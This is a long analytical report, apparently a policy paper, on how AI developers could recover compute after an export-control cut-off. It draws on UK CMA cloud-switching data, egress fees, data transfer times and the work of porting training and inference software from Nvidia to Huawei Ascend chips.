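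The formula also assumes that replacement compute arrives all at once and that the gap then stays the same. In practice, chips arrive in batches, and suppliers add capacity. If the gap in the example shrank steadily from one half at month six to nothing at month 24, the loss would be $735 million instead of $1,050 million. Growth in demand increases the loss. A developer that had planned to double its compute over those two years would lose more than the formula shows, because v measures only the work it was already doing.

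Each user's recovery also depends on what other users do. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that backup suppliers become congested when one disruption hits several companies, and that suppliers may underestimate how long they need to recover. Both problems apply here. Every restricted customer of Southeast Asia's data centres could look for Chinese chips in the same few months, which would make any forecast of R for a single user too short.

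The calculation leaves out smuggling and false company structures, which could let a user keep some of its compute, and licences, which could let a user keep all of its compute. It does not discount losses over the horizon. It measures only the cost to the user, in dollars, and not progress toward the controlling state's aim, which might be to delay a military application or keep its own companies ahead. It also excludes the revenue that the state's cloud providers lose while the control lasts.

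## What cloud markets show about lock-in

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers in the United Kingdom switch provider each year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of final decision* (2025), which also concluded that competition was not working well. The authority had investigated the market for almost two years after a referral from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study* (2023) describes providers that compete mainly for companies moving to the cloud for the first time, and customers who tend to buy more from their first provider over time.

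Whether that figure is evidence that moving takes years depends on how the CMA counted and why customers stayed.

### How the CMA counted switchers

The CMA gave little weight to the available surveys. AWS and Microsoft submitted one that asked companies whether they had ever switched one of their cloud infrastructure providers. The CMA's *Provisional decision report* (2025) explains that a company could answer yes after moving a few applications, or could confuse switching with adding a second provider.

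The CMA instead used customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google for 2020 to 2023, which gave each customer's name and yearly spending. It excluded customers who spent less than $1,000 a year with a provider. Under the test in the CMA's *Appendix H*, a customer counted as a switcher if its spending with one provider fell by at least 85% in a year and its spending with the others rose by at least 60% of that fall. For example, a company that cut its Microsoft bill from $11,000 to $1,000 had to spend at least $6,000 more with AWS or Google.

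| Year | Customers on the lists | Switchers | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36,310 | 41 | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 42,325 | 38 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 2022 | 47,031 | 41 | 0.09% | 0.13% |

The measured rate is about one customer in a thousand, well below the 1% in the final decision. Most switchers were small, with yearly bills of roughly $1,000 to $5,000. But the 41 customers that switched in 2022 moved $9.1 million in total, an average of about $220,000 each. A few large customers must account for nearly all of that sum, so moving a substantial system within a year is rare but possible.

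The CMA accepts that its figures are probably too low. The figures exclude moves to or from smaller providers such as Oracle and IBM, and they miss customers whose names differ too much between lists. The one-year window also misses gradual moves. A company that cut its AWS bill from $1 million to $400,000 and then to $100,000 would have moved 90% of its spending without counting as a switcher, because neither yearly fall (60%, then 75%) was large enough. Even if the CMA missed nine out of every ten switchers, the true rate would be only about 1% a year.

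The count also excludes customers who keep their old systems where they are and put new work with another provider. In a fast-growing market, this can shift much of a customer's computing. UK cloud spending has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. A customer that grew at 30%, kept its existing work on AWS and put everything new on Google would have more than half its spending with Google after three years, and the CMA would record no switch. Although almost nobody switched between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's share of the infrastructure market rose and AWS's fell.

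### How customers use several clouds

AWS's economists disputed the CMA's account, arguing that customers often switch and often use several clouds, and that the CMA's own data showed this once customers were weighted by spending. They have a point about the use of several clouds. The CMA's *Appendix I* reports that only 7.5% of customers used at least two of the big three providers in 2023, but that those customers accounted for 40.8% of spending. Around 2% of customers with bills under $10,000 used at least two, compared with 50–60% of those with bills over $20 million. On this evidence, Biglaiser and colleagues' impression that most organisations of any significant size use several clouds holds only for the very largest spenders.

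Customers with two clouds typically spend about 80% of their budget on one and 20% on the other. Among those spending over $20 million, the main provider's share was 85% in 2023. When single-provider customers of that size are included, the average share going to other providers is only about 8%.

Interviews show whether a customer's clouds work together, which the lists don't. The CMA commissioned the market research firm Jigsaw to conduct 60 interviews at 50 companies, and *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research* (2024) describes the results. Most interviewees' companies either used one provider or ran separate workloads on two or three. A transport company, for instance, kept its ticketing on AWS and its older internal systems on Azure, and the two had no need to exchange data. A few companies integrated their clouds, usually to combine Google's BigQuery analytics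 service with another provider's infrastructure. Jigsaw found no company that ran a full duplicate of its systems on a second cloud, although some had plans and tools for moving in an emergency.

For a company facing a cut-off, a second cloud of this kind helps less than its share of spending suggests. If AWS stopped serving the transport company, its engineers would know Azure but would have to rebuild the ticketing system there before the company could use it to sell tickets. If the second cloud is also American, it may add nothing to m, the unaffected share of compute in the loss formula.

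### Why customers stay

The CMA drew Jigsaw's interviewees at random from the customer lists of five providers, added some larger spenders, and excluded public bodies. Customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google qualified only if they spent at least $100,000 a year. The sample of fifty companies is too small for meaningful percentages, and Jigsaw did not score the reasons people gave. The ranking below is therefore based on how readily interviewees raised each reason and on Jigsaw's comparisons between the reasons.

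The most common reason customers don't switch is that they see little to gain. Many interviewees thought the main providers' services were about 80% the same. Other customers told the CMA that when one provider introduces something new, its rivals soon match it.

Proprietary services are a second source of lock-in. A mobile games company stored its data in DynamoDB, an AWS database, and knew of no equivalent elsewhere. Leaving would mean converting the data and rewriting the code that uses it. Identity checks, audit logs and monitoring also differ from cloud to cloud. When the CMA asked large customers which services they would not be willing to move, the services they named made up a large part of some customers' spending and a much smaller part of others'.

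Skills and staff time are the third source of lock-in. Most engineers know one cloud well, and a migration takes them away from the company's own products. In Jigsaw's view, this makes the technical problems worse, because interviewees generally believed they could solve them with enough people and time.

The fourth factor is committed-spend discounts, which customers get for promising to spend a minimum amount. Large companies almost always have one, but interviewees described these discounts as one consideration among several.

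Software licensing ranks fifth, though its influence may be greater. Few interviewees named it, but many companies had chosen Azure years earlier because they already used Microsoft's other products. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for its software than it charges its own cloud customers, and that customers usually can't use their existing licences for certain products on those two rivals' clouds.

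Egress fees rank last among the barriers to switching. One customer in the CMA's *Appendix O* said the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, but the CMA's final decision treats them as a key commercial barrier. Interviews could understate their effect, because customers who rule out a move over the engineering work may never calculate the fees.

A forced exit changes the importance of each reason:

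| Reason for staying | Effect after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Little to gain | Disappears, because the old service is no longer an option |
| Proprietary services | Remains, and lengthens recovery |
| Skills and staff time | Remains, but the company can put more people on the move |
| Committed-spend discount | Mostly disappears, though recovering money paid in advance may take time |
| Software licensing | Remains for business systems, but matters little for AI training |
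| Egress fees | Remains, as a small part of the bill for most customers |

Proprietary services and skills therefore matter most after a cut-off, and they are difficult to measure from outside the company.

### How a committed-spend contract works

In a committed-spend contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider over several years in return for a percentage discount on its bill. The CMA's *Committed spend agreements working paper* (2024) gives an example of a customer that needs 100 units of cloud services at a list price of £1 each. It can't easily move 75 of them, but could buy the other 25 from a rival. Its existing provider takes 2% off the whole bill if the customer commits to buying at least 95 units.

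The customer can move five units and keep its discount, so a rival can win those by matching the 2%. If the customer moves a sixth, it loses the discount on the 94 units that stay, and the rival would have to offer 33% off all six to make up for that loss. A larger order spreads the loss over more units, but a rival that won all 25 would still have to take 8% off each one, four times the original discount.

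The 2% discount that makes it hard for a rival to compete on price is a weak obstacle to a customer that wants protection from a cut-off and doesn't need its second supplier to be cheaper. If the customer buys 25 units from an unaffected supplier at the full list price, its total bill is £100 instead of £98, so it raises m from zero to 0.25 for an extra 2%. With a 10% discount, the same move would raise the bill from £90 to £100, or by 11%.

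A customer that diversifies mid-contract may also have to pay for services it committed to but did not use, so it is cheaper to wait for renewal. In the CMA's *Appendix V*, the longest contracts ran for six to eight years at AWS and eight to ten at Microsoft, although others lasted two years or less. To meet their targets, some customers bought services they didn't need or moved more work to the provider than they otherwise would have. The CMA's final decision found that these contracts do not harm competition in their present form, because rivals can profitably compete against them. The contracts can still leave a customer more dependent on one provider when its access is cut off. Chinese customers' reservations of five to seven years in Southeast Asia probably have a similar effect, since they commit money that could have paid for a second supplier.

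### Why the switching rate is not a migration time

Suppose two companies each pay $10 million a year for cloud services and could save 3% by moving, or $900,000 over three years. The first could move in three months for $1 million, while the second would need two years and $20 million. Neither moves because the cost exceeds the savings, so they look identical in the CMA's count. But after a cut-off, the second would need eight times as long as the first to recover.

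A senior engineer at a leisure company told Jigsaw that changing cloud provider would cost seven figures, meaning at least £1 million (about $1.3 million). The company was among the high spenders, who paid very roughly $1.6 million to $5 million a year. Even at that minimum, a rival would have to charge between 9% and 27% less over three years to cover the cost of the move. Customers described the big providers' prices as broadly equivalent, so offers that good are probably uncommon. The engineer could imagine leaving if a new owner shut Azure down, but said "it would have to be something really dramatic."

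The rate is also low because the market is young. Most companies interviewed for Ofcom's study were still moving into the cloud, so they had little reason to begin a second migration.

Companies that moved are a better guide to recovery time than the switching rate. Jigsaw reports moves that took start-ups a few weeks and larger or more complex companies months or years. An online retailer expected one month of work and needed about three. A media company took around four months to leave AWS for Google and lost two months of staff effort on its main business. One customer that had not moved told the CMA it estimated that switching would take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees.

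These times could be too short or too long for a forced exit. They could be too short because companies that chose to move probably had simpler systems than those that stayed. Those companies also chose when to start, and usually ran the old and new systems side by side until the new one worked. A restricted customer can run both only until its provider has to stop, which under the November rule could be 17 February. The times could be too long because voluntary movers had to fit the work around their engineers' other work, while a company that has lost its compute can give the move priority.

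The switchers in the CMA's count all moved between AWS, Microsoft and Google, which offer similar services and had capacity for them. But a Chinese developer leaving US-controlled compute also has to find a supplier with different chips and spare capacity.

### Whether AI workloads are easier to move

Very little of this evidence concerns AI training. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI model developers, rent AI chips as infrastructure, so we can learn almost nothing about them from a rate calculated from tens of thousands of ordinary businesses.

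One of Jigsaw's interviewees, a start-up that sells AI forecasts, did run such workloads. It kept its core systems in a private data centre and used Google as its main public cloud. When the private data centre was full, its software sent research jobs to whichever provider had chips available at a good price, including AWS, Azure and smaller firms such as Lambda. Research jobs suit this arrangement because they read a set of data, run for hours or days and write out a result, whereas a service that customers depend on must stay available throughout a move. Even so, the founder thought two or three people could switch the company's main cloud in a week. The company had described its infrastructure in code, which software could use to recreate it on another provider.

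Managed AI services are harder to leave. Another company in Jigsaw's sample moved from AWS to Google for £300,000 of free credits, and reconfiguring its AI services was one of the worst parts of the move.

Cloud providers also compete on price for model developers. The CMA saw internal documents showing that one provider had lowered the average price of its chip rentals to win generative AI deals and expected further reductions by the end of 2025. These discounts do not settle how easily developers can switch providers. Developers may be getting lower prices because they can easily move, but in Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model, sellers also cut their first price when they expect customers to be stuck later.

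The start-up could easily change provider while keeping the same kind of chip. Nvidia chips supply most of the big providers' AI capacity, so software written for them runs on any of those clouds with modest changes. Some developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google when the CMA reported, and it said in October 2025 that it used both companies' own chips as well as Nvidia's. A developer with that experience has already done much of the learning needed to change chips. But US companies design all three kinds, so a restricted developer that copied this arrangement would still depend entirely on US-designed chips.

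Customers who buy access to a finished model have the least to move. They usually pay for what they use, and switching models may take little more than changing an address in their software and retesting their prompts. How easily they can change cloud depends on where their model is available. In the CMA's 2024 list of models on the main platforms, Meta's Llama models appeared on AWS, Microsoft and Google, while only Microsoft offered OpenAI's. A customer using Llama could change cloud and keep the same model, but a customer using OpenAI's models through Microsoft would have had to change both or buy from OpenAI directly. The models on that list are now old. Still, some of Jigsaw's interviewees expected AI platforms to become another source of lock-in as companies build more of their systems around one provider's tools. A company can reduce that risk by licensing a model to run on its own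 systems. It then keeps the model if it loses the provider, but still needs chips to run it on.

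## Moving the data: fees and transfer times

A developer that owns its model and training data must still copy them out of its old provider's data centre before it can use them elsewhere. The copying takes time, and the provider charges an egress fee for it. This fee is far too small to keep a large AI developer from switching providers when its access is restricted, although European regulators have treated it as a barrier to switching.

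### What the three largest providers charge

Cloud providers let customers bring data in for free but charge by the gigabyte to take it out, at rates that fall in steps as the customer moves more in a month. Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* lists rates from 8.7 cents per gigabyte down to 5 cents for data leaving North America or Europe. *What is AWS data transfer pricing?*, a page from AWS's competitor Cloudflare, gives almost the same range for AWS. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists higher starting rates, but Google also sells a cheaper "standard" service that sends data over the public internet for more of its journey.

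| Provider and route | First price per GB | Lowest listed price per GB | 10 petabytes at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 9 cents | 5 cents | about $500,000 |
| Microsoft, from North America or Europe | 8.7 cents | 5 cents | about $500,000 |
| Microsoft, from Asia | 12 cents | 8 cents | about $800,000 |
| Google, standard service | 8.5 cents | 4.5 cents | about $420,000 |
| Google, premium service to North America | 12 cents | 8 cents | about $750,000 |
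| Google, premium service to mainland China | 23 cents | 20 cents | about $1.9 million |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The totals are probably the most a customer would pay, because all three providers invite customers who move more than about 500 terabytes a month to negotiate. Sending data over a direct line to the provider's network also costs less per gigabyte than sending it over the internet, according to the CMA's *Egress fees working paper* (2024), although the customer pays an hourly charge for the line.

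### The fee against the rent

Moving 10 petabytes of training data costs $500,000 to $900,000 at 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte. A developer with that much data might be renting 10,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $18 million a month at $2.50 per chip per hour.

Recent rents are somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index price of $2.74 for completed rentals on 16 October and a median advertised price of $3.53 that week. At $2.74, the 10,000 chips cost $27,400 an hour, or $20 million a month. The egress fee therefore equals between 18 and 33 hours of rent. Even Google's price for sending the data to mainland China is less than three days of rent.

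The fee matters even less to users of newer chips. The implied rent for a B200 was $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, so rents could fall. But even if H100 rents halved, the fee for 10 petabytes would be less than three days of rent.

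More data would not change this much, because the speed of the line limits how fast transfer fees can add up. A line that carries 100 gigabits per second can move 45 terabytes an hour, which costs about $4,000 at 9 cents per gigabyte. A developer that used the line at full capacity around the clock would add only 15% to its rental bill.

### How long the copy takes

The table assumes that the line runs at full speed throughout. Real transfers are slower, so at half speed each time would double.

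| What the developer moves | Fee at 5 to 9 cents per GB | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | $50 to $90 | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Text for training, 60 terabytes | $3,000 to $5,400 | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| Images and video, 10 petabytes | $500,000 to $900,000 | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |

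One terabyte holds the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. Sixty terabytes holds roughly 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at four bytes each. A developer that trains only on text can therefore move everything it needs in a day over an ordinary business line, for less than the price of a used car. The 10 petabytes in the main example would suit a developer that trains on video.

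For that developer, the speed of the line matters more than the fee. The November rule gave existing customers 90 days, and moving all the data over a 10-gigabit line would take 93. The developer could order a faster line, leave behind data it can download again, or have the provider load the files onto a storage device and ship it. The move would also be slow if the new data centre had a poor international connection or not enough storage ready.

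The developer can keep training while it copies the data. If it stopped its chips for the nine days the copy takes on a 100-gigabit line, it would waste about $6 million of rent, at least six times the fee. The earlier calculation of recovery time included one month for moving the data, out of a possible 12. A developer with a fast line could finish the copy in less than a month, during the notice period, so moving the data would add nothing to its recovery time.

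### Firms with more data than computing

Egress fees are a much heavier burden on a firm that stores a lot and computes little. Suppose a television archive keeps 500 terabytes with Google. The price comparison page *Google Cloud pricing* (2026) lists storage at about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, so the archive pays $10,000 a month for storage and perhaps $5,000 for everything else. Moving all its data out over Google's premium service would cost about $38,000, or two and a half times its monthly bill. At the same Google prices, the AI developer with 10 petabytes would pay the equivalent of 27 hours of rent.

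The archive pays the $38,000 cost of leaving only once. If it kept its files with Google and sent 100 terabytes a month to another cloud for analysis, it would pay about $7,800 a month in fees, raising its bill by half. After five months, these fees would exceed the cost of leaving.

Estimates of what customers pay vary widely. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) puts data transfer at 10–20% of AWS spending in many cases, a figure that also includes traffic within AWS. The head of Wasabi, a storage company that competes with the big providers, told the trade publication DCD that some customers had reported that egress fees made up half their bill. AWS told DCD that more than 90% of its customers pay no egress fees, because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, replied that most of those customers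 are tiny test accounts like the 18 he has.

### Free exits and what they leave out

In early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft each stopped charging egress fees to departing customers worldwide. The CMA's *Appendix N* sets out the conditions. Customers had to apply first and finish within 60 days, which for 10 petabytes means running a 15-gigabit-per-second connection at full capacity for all 60 days. AWS and Google base the credit on the amount of data the customer has stored, so it covers one copy. A customer that runs its old and new systems side by side and keeps syncing them may have to pay for the additional transfers. Microsoft pays the credit only after the customer has moved out and cancelled its subscriptions.

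The largest omission from these programmes is continuous traffic between clouds, so a customer that keeps using its old provider alongside a new one gets nothing from them. The television archive would spend the most on this kind of traffic. Wasabi's head called Google's offer "window dressing" because of this omission.

The EU Data Act goes further for customers in the European Union. Since January 2024, it has limited what a provider can charge a departing customer to the provider's own cost of the switch. From 12 January 2027, it bans these charges entirely. Providers can still bill customers at cost for continuous traffic between clouds.

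In the United Kingdom, Amazon and Microsoft made similar promises to the CMA, which published them on 31 March in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both will give UK customers at least 180 days to leave without egress fees, even if they move only one service. They will write these terms into contracts, reduce the price of continuous traffic to cost, and build direct links between their data centres and Google's. AWS is offering a free allowance on its links.

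| Measure | Who benefits | Charge for leaving | Charge for continuous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' own programmes | Customers worldwide | None, on conditions | Full price |
| EU Data Act | EU customers | At cost now, none from 12 January 2027 | At cost |
| 2026 UK commitments | UK customers of AWS and Microsoft | None for at least 180 days | At cost |

The UK commitments are voluntary. The CMA accepted them instead of taking the binding route that its own inquiry had recommended (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). An executive at Civo, a smaller British cloud provider, told The Stack that such promises are difficult to enforce. AWS's new terms also limit the at-cost price to data going to another cloud provider, so the archive would still pay full price to send films to its viewers. The CMA said more was needed to help customers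 use several clouds and promised to review progress after six months.

These measures work slightly against compute access controls, because competition authorities in allied countries are lowering the exit costs that help such controls last. The US Federal Trade Commission has also reported complaints that egress fees discourage switching. Google waives its exit fees for customers moving to any other cloud provider or to their own data centre, so a company moving its files to Alibaba would apparently qualify. The waiver makes little difference to a large AI developer, which saves about a day's rent. The direct links and common technical standards in the UK package could eventually matter more, because they reduce engineering work, but so far they connect only American clouds.

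### Do the fees reflect costs?

Providers defend egress fees by saying that moving data costs them money. Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues' model of competing clouds makes the strongest case for this argument. Suppose a transfer costs the old provider $50,000, rebuilding its systems costs the customer $1 million, and the new service is worth $1,020,000 more to the customer than the old one. With no egress fee, the customer moves and gains $20,000, but the provider loses $50,000, so together they are $30,000 worse off. A fee of $50,000 would prevent this. A fee of $500,000, however, would also stop customers for whom the new service was worth $1.4 million more, even though moving them would cost only $1,050,000 in total. Biglaiser and colleagues conclude that switching is efficient when the fee equals the provider's cost. A complete ban on egress fees, like the EU's, can therefore cause too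 much switching, although the loss is small if transfers are cheap.

List prices appear to be well above cost. Ofcom found that the three largest providers charged five to ten times as much as smaller rivals such as OVHcloud and Oracle. AWS (2010) announced a price of 8 cents per gigabyte for customers moving more than 150 terabytes a month. The equivalent price today is 5 cents, a fall of less than 3% a year. Quinn told DCD that cloud customers are "still paying 1990s prices for bandwidth". In May 2026, Google Cloud doubled the North American price of some direct connections from 4 to 8 cents, citing its network investments and a wish to "align pricing with the value and performance of these services". This explanation suggests that Google does not base these prices on cost.

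A provider can afford to waive a fee that few customers would ever pay, even if the fee covers a real cost. Free exits therefore don't prove that the fees were never necessary, contrary to what OVHcloud's chief legal officer argued.

Another defence is that the fees are too small to matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Defense of Egress Fees* (2026) says that the panic over them "makes a mountain out of a molehill" and distracts from harder problems such as interoperability and software licensing. This is right about AI developers who want to leave, but much less convincing for the television archive or any firm that wants to use two clouds every day.

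### Getting data out after a cut-off

These calculations assume that the customer can still reach its files. The November rule probably allows this, because its threshold concerns computing power. A Chinese customer could stop renting chips by 17 February and keep paying for storage while it copied its data. But a provider worried about its future chip supply might prefer to close the whole account. Google accepts applications for free exit only before the customer's contract ends, and AWS requires approval before the data moves, so a customer whose account closes suddenly could lose both the fee waiver and the time to copy its data. A broader control, such as a ban on all dealings with a named company, might leave that company no lawful way to collect its files from a US provider.

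A user can protect itself by keeping the original data somewhere else. DCD describes companies that store their data on their own premises, send copies to a cloud for processing and abandon the copies there. Uploads are free, and leaving the copies behind avoids egress fees. DCD put the price of a 32-terabyte hard drive at about $700 in 2024. Storing 10 petabytes would take 313 of these drives, costing about $220,000. That is less than half the lowest fee in the main example, though servers, power and spare copies would cost extra.

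The user would still need to copy out whatever it produced in the cloud. For a developer in the middle of a training run, the most valuable file is the latest checkpoint, a saved state from which the run can resume. Copying out a 5-terabyte checkpoint every day would cost $250 to $450 a day. If a developer had copied none out and lost access without notice three months into a run on 10,000 H100 chips, it would lose work that had cost $60 million in rent.

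## Moving the software: between clouds and between chips

A saved checkpoint is useful only if the new supplier's machines can run the software that reads it. The work this takes depends on what the developer is changing. Some developers change clouds but keep the same type of chip, while others also have to replace databases and similar services that only their old provider sells. A developer that leaves Nvidia chips for a different design, such as Huawei's Ascend, must port the software that does the calculations. Porting usually takes the longest, and it is the only one of these changes that can take a Chinese developer outside the scope of the November rule.

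### Changing cloud but keeping Nvidia chips

A developer that rents bare Nvidia machines usually packs its training program into a container, a file that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Engineers can copy the container to another cloud and run it there. The container does not include the driver, the software on each machine that controls the chip, so the engineers must check that the new provider's version is compatible.

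The systems around the training program take longer to move. Training data usually sits in the provider's bulk storage, and a shared file system feeds it to the chips. Many providers accept the same storage commands as AWS, so the program may need only a new address and password, but the engineers still have to test whether the storage can keep thousands of chips supplied. The chips also exchange results over a network during every training step. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, works on any cloud, but AWS has its own network hardware where many other providers use InfiniBand, a type of high-speed connection, and each needs different settings. A badly configured network slows training but still gives correct results, so the mistake is easy to miss. The engineers must also adapt the scripts that queue jobs and restart them when a machine fails.

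Engineers can check the move by resuming the same checkpoint on both clouds and comparing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the two loss curves match for a few hundred steps, the new system is probably doing the same calculation.

The start-up founder was describing this kind of move when telling Jigsaw that two or three people could switch the company's main cloud in a week, which is two to three person-weeks of work. A developer with thousands of chips would probably need several weeks, mostly to test at full scale.

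This move does not free a Chinese developer from the licence requirement, but it helps if the developer's provider closes its account and another provider holds a licence. Most of the software work would be the same for a company that gets permission to buy H200 chips for its own building in China, but that company would also have to run the machines itself.

### Replacing services that only one provider sells

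The mobile games company that stored its data in AWS's DynamoDB would have more to rebuild, because DynamoDB has its own way of arranging records and its own commands for reading them. After converting the data and rewriting the code, the company's engineers would probably send each new record to both the old and new databases for a while and compare the results before switching players over.

Identity services control which people and programs can open which files. Each provider has its own format for these permissions, so engineers must rewrite them when they switch providers. A mistake can block a program that needs access or expose private data.

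Serverless services create a similar tie. The customer supplies short pieces of code, and the provider runs them in response to events such as a player uploading a picture. The code is often ordinary and easy to move, but the connections that start it and pass on its results are specific to the provider. Biglaiser and colleagues describe serverless computing as a version of platform services in which customers hand over more and more of the management, and note that it may affect how easily customers can switch. Companies that have used the cloud since they were founded are probably the most exposed, because their systems have never run anywhere else.

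The media company's move from AWS to Google took around four months, which gives a rough idea of the time involved, although that figure covers everything it moved. For an AI developer, the work mostly concerns the product around the model, such as user accounts, billing and chat histories. Some engineers can do this while others port the training software, so it need not lengthen recovery. A restricted developer may even be able to leave these services where they are, since the November rule applies to advanced chips, not databases. Requests would then travel between two clouds, adding some delay and a continuing egress fee.

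### The software between a model and its chip

CUDA is the software platform through which programs use Nvidia's chips. Most AI developers write little CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. For each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that performs that operation on the chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent almost twenty years writing and tuning kernels for its chips. An Ascend chip can't run them, so someone has to supply a replacement for each one.

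Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is called CANN. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes how most of its parts correspond to Nvidia's:

| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's add-on, or Huawei's own MindSpore | Remove instructions that name Nvidia hardware |
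| Kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN library | Find or write missing kernels |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | ACL Graph | Combine operations by hand or accept lower speed |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Divide the model differently among the chips |

A gap in one layer can stop the program or only slow it down. The Ascend serving software that Yu used had no counterpart to TorchInductor, which combines several operations into a single kernel while a program runs. When the library has no ready-made kernel for a combination of operations, the chip performs them one at a time.

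Kernels must also suit the chip's design. An Ascend chip has one unit for multiplying matrices and another, the vector unit, for simpler steps such as adding two lists of numbers. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from the AI laboratory of the state-owned phone company China Telecom, describes the Ascend 910C as strong at matrix multiplication but relatively short of vector capacity and memory bandwidth. The laboratory compared two model designs of similar size, one with 60 layers and one with 45 wider layers. It chose the wider design because it spent more of its time multiplying matrices, and training ran about 10% faster. Developers can make this choice only before training begins, so one that wants to keep training an existing model has to tune the kernels instead.

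Differences in number formats add more work. An H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the Ascend 910C does not support them, so a developer that relied on them must store those numbers in 16 bits, which takes twice the memory. Huawei added 8-bit training formats with its newer Ascend 950. Yu's two deployments of models from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash family roughly illustrate the difference for a trained model. A version compressed to 8-bit numbers took up about 300 gigabytes, while a 16-bit version that could also process images took up about 540.

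### How much speed a port loses

Developers measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a public research body, measured it while training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. The team's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), gives an MFU of 11.67% with the publicly available training set-up and 34.22% after the team reorganised communication and rewrote important kernels, so the same chips trained the model almost three times as fast.

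In the team's measurements, communication between chips took 52% of the chips' working time. Of the time left for calculation, about a quarter went on kernels for sparse attention, a technique that lets a model look back at only the most relevant parts of a long text. The matrix kernels kept their part of the chip busy more than 90% of the time, but in the sparse-attention kernels the vector unit was calculating only about 9.5% of the time, because the chip was mostly fetching scattered pieces of data.

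These percentages affect the lasting gap in the loss formula. The earlier estimate of training time assumed that a job reaches 40% of a chip's peak speed. Suppose a developer replaced its Nvidia chips with Ascend chips of the same total peak speed. It would get only 29% of its old output at an MFU of 11.67%, and 86% after tuning. The comparison is rough, because a model as complicated as V4-Pro might not reach 40% on Nvidia chips either. But it shows that a ported program can run before most of the lost compute is recovered, a shortfall that counting replacement chips would miss.

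### Serving models on Chinese chips

Inference, or running a finished model, moves to new chips more easily than training. Inference only has to calculate the model's answer, while training also needs a backward pass that calculates how to adjust every parameter. Inference can also run as many separate copies, each on a few chips, so if one copy crashes, the operator restarts it and loses a few requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, and one failure can send all of them back to the last checkpoint.

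According to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference by June 2026. Small models can move between chips very quickly. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, recently said that more than ten domestic chipmakers supported its 9-billion-parameter SenseNova Loop model on the day of its release.

Large models have been harder. Yu deployed the two DeepSeek-V4-Flash versions on a single system of 16 Ascend 910 chips, using the public Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Both worked correctly only after twelve changes to the source code. Yu also switched off several performance features because they produced errors or made the service unstable. Under heavy load, the chips sometimes failed with memory faults that nobody could diagnose from the serving software, so a separate program checked the service every 30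 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The compressed model worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

The most dangerous faults left the program running. In one, the software merged several parallel streams of data inside the model whenever it passed them between groups of chips, which corrupted the answers without an error message. Other defects appeared only at the first real request, after a seemingly normal start-up. Yu concludes that engineering effort is the main cost of using such chips, ahead of hardware, and that part of this cost recurs with every new software version. The study covers one system and one line of software, and Yu deliberately chose models with unusually demanding designs.

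DeepSeek has since taken over much of this work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six of its software libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) interpret this as a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI laboratory, and DeepSeek, which has models but cannot buy the compute it needs. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on both Nvidia and Ascend 950 chips (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). The company says the software already handles large-scale user traffic for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend. Chu writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and the performance figures are DeepSeek's own, but other developers can now check them by running the published code.

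With this release, DeepSeek has done much of the learning for anyone who wants to run the same model on the same chip. Developers with a different model or older Ascend chips benefit less.

### Training on Chinese chips

Small training jobs have been portable for some time. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a method that teaches models to reason more briefly. The researchers first developed it on Nvidia chips, then repeated it with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips. To do so, they had to turn off a compiler feature, stop splitting the model across chips and change how it stored earlier parts of a text. The trained model was about as accurate as the original on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Large models have also been trained on Ascend. In 2025, Huawei's own researchers used only Ascend chips to train a family of models that process both images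 and text, the largest with 671 billion parameters (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *MindVL*, 2025).

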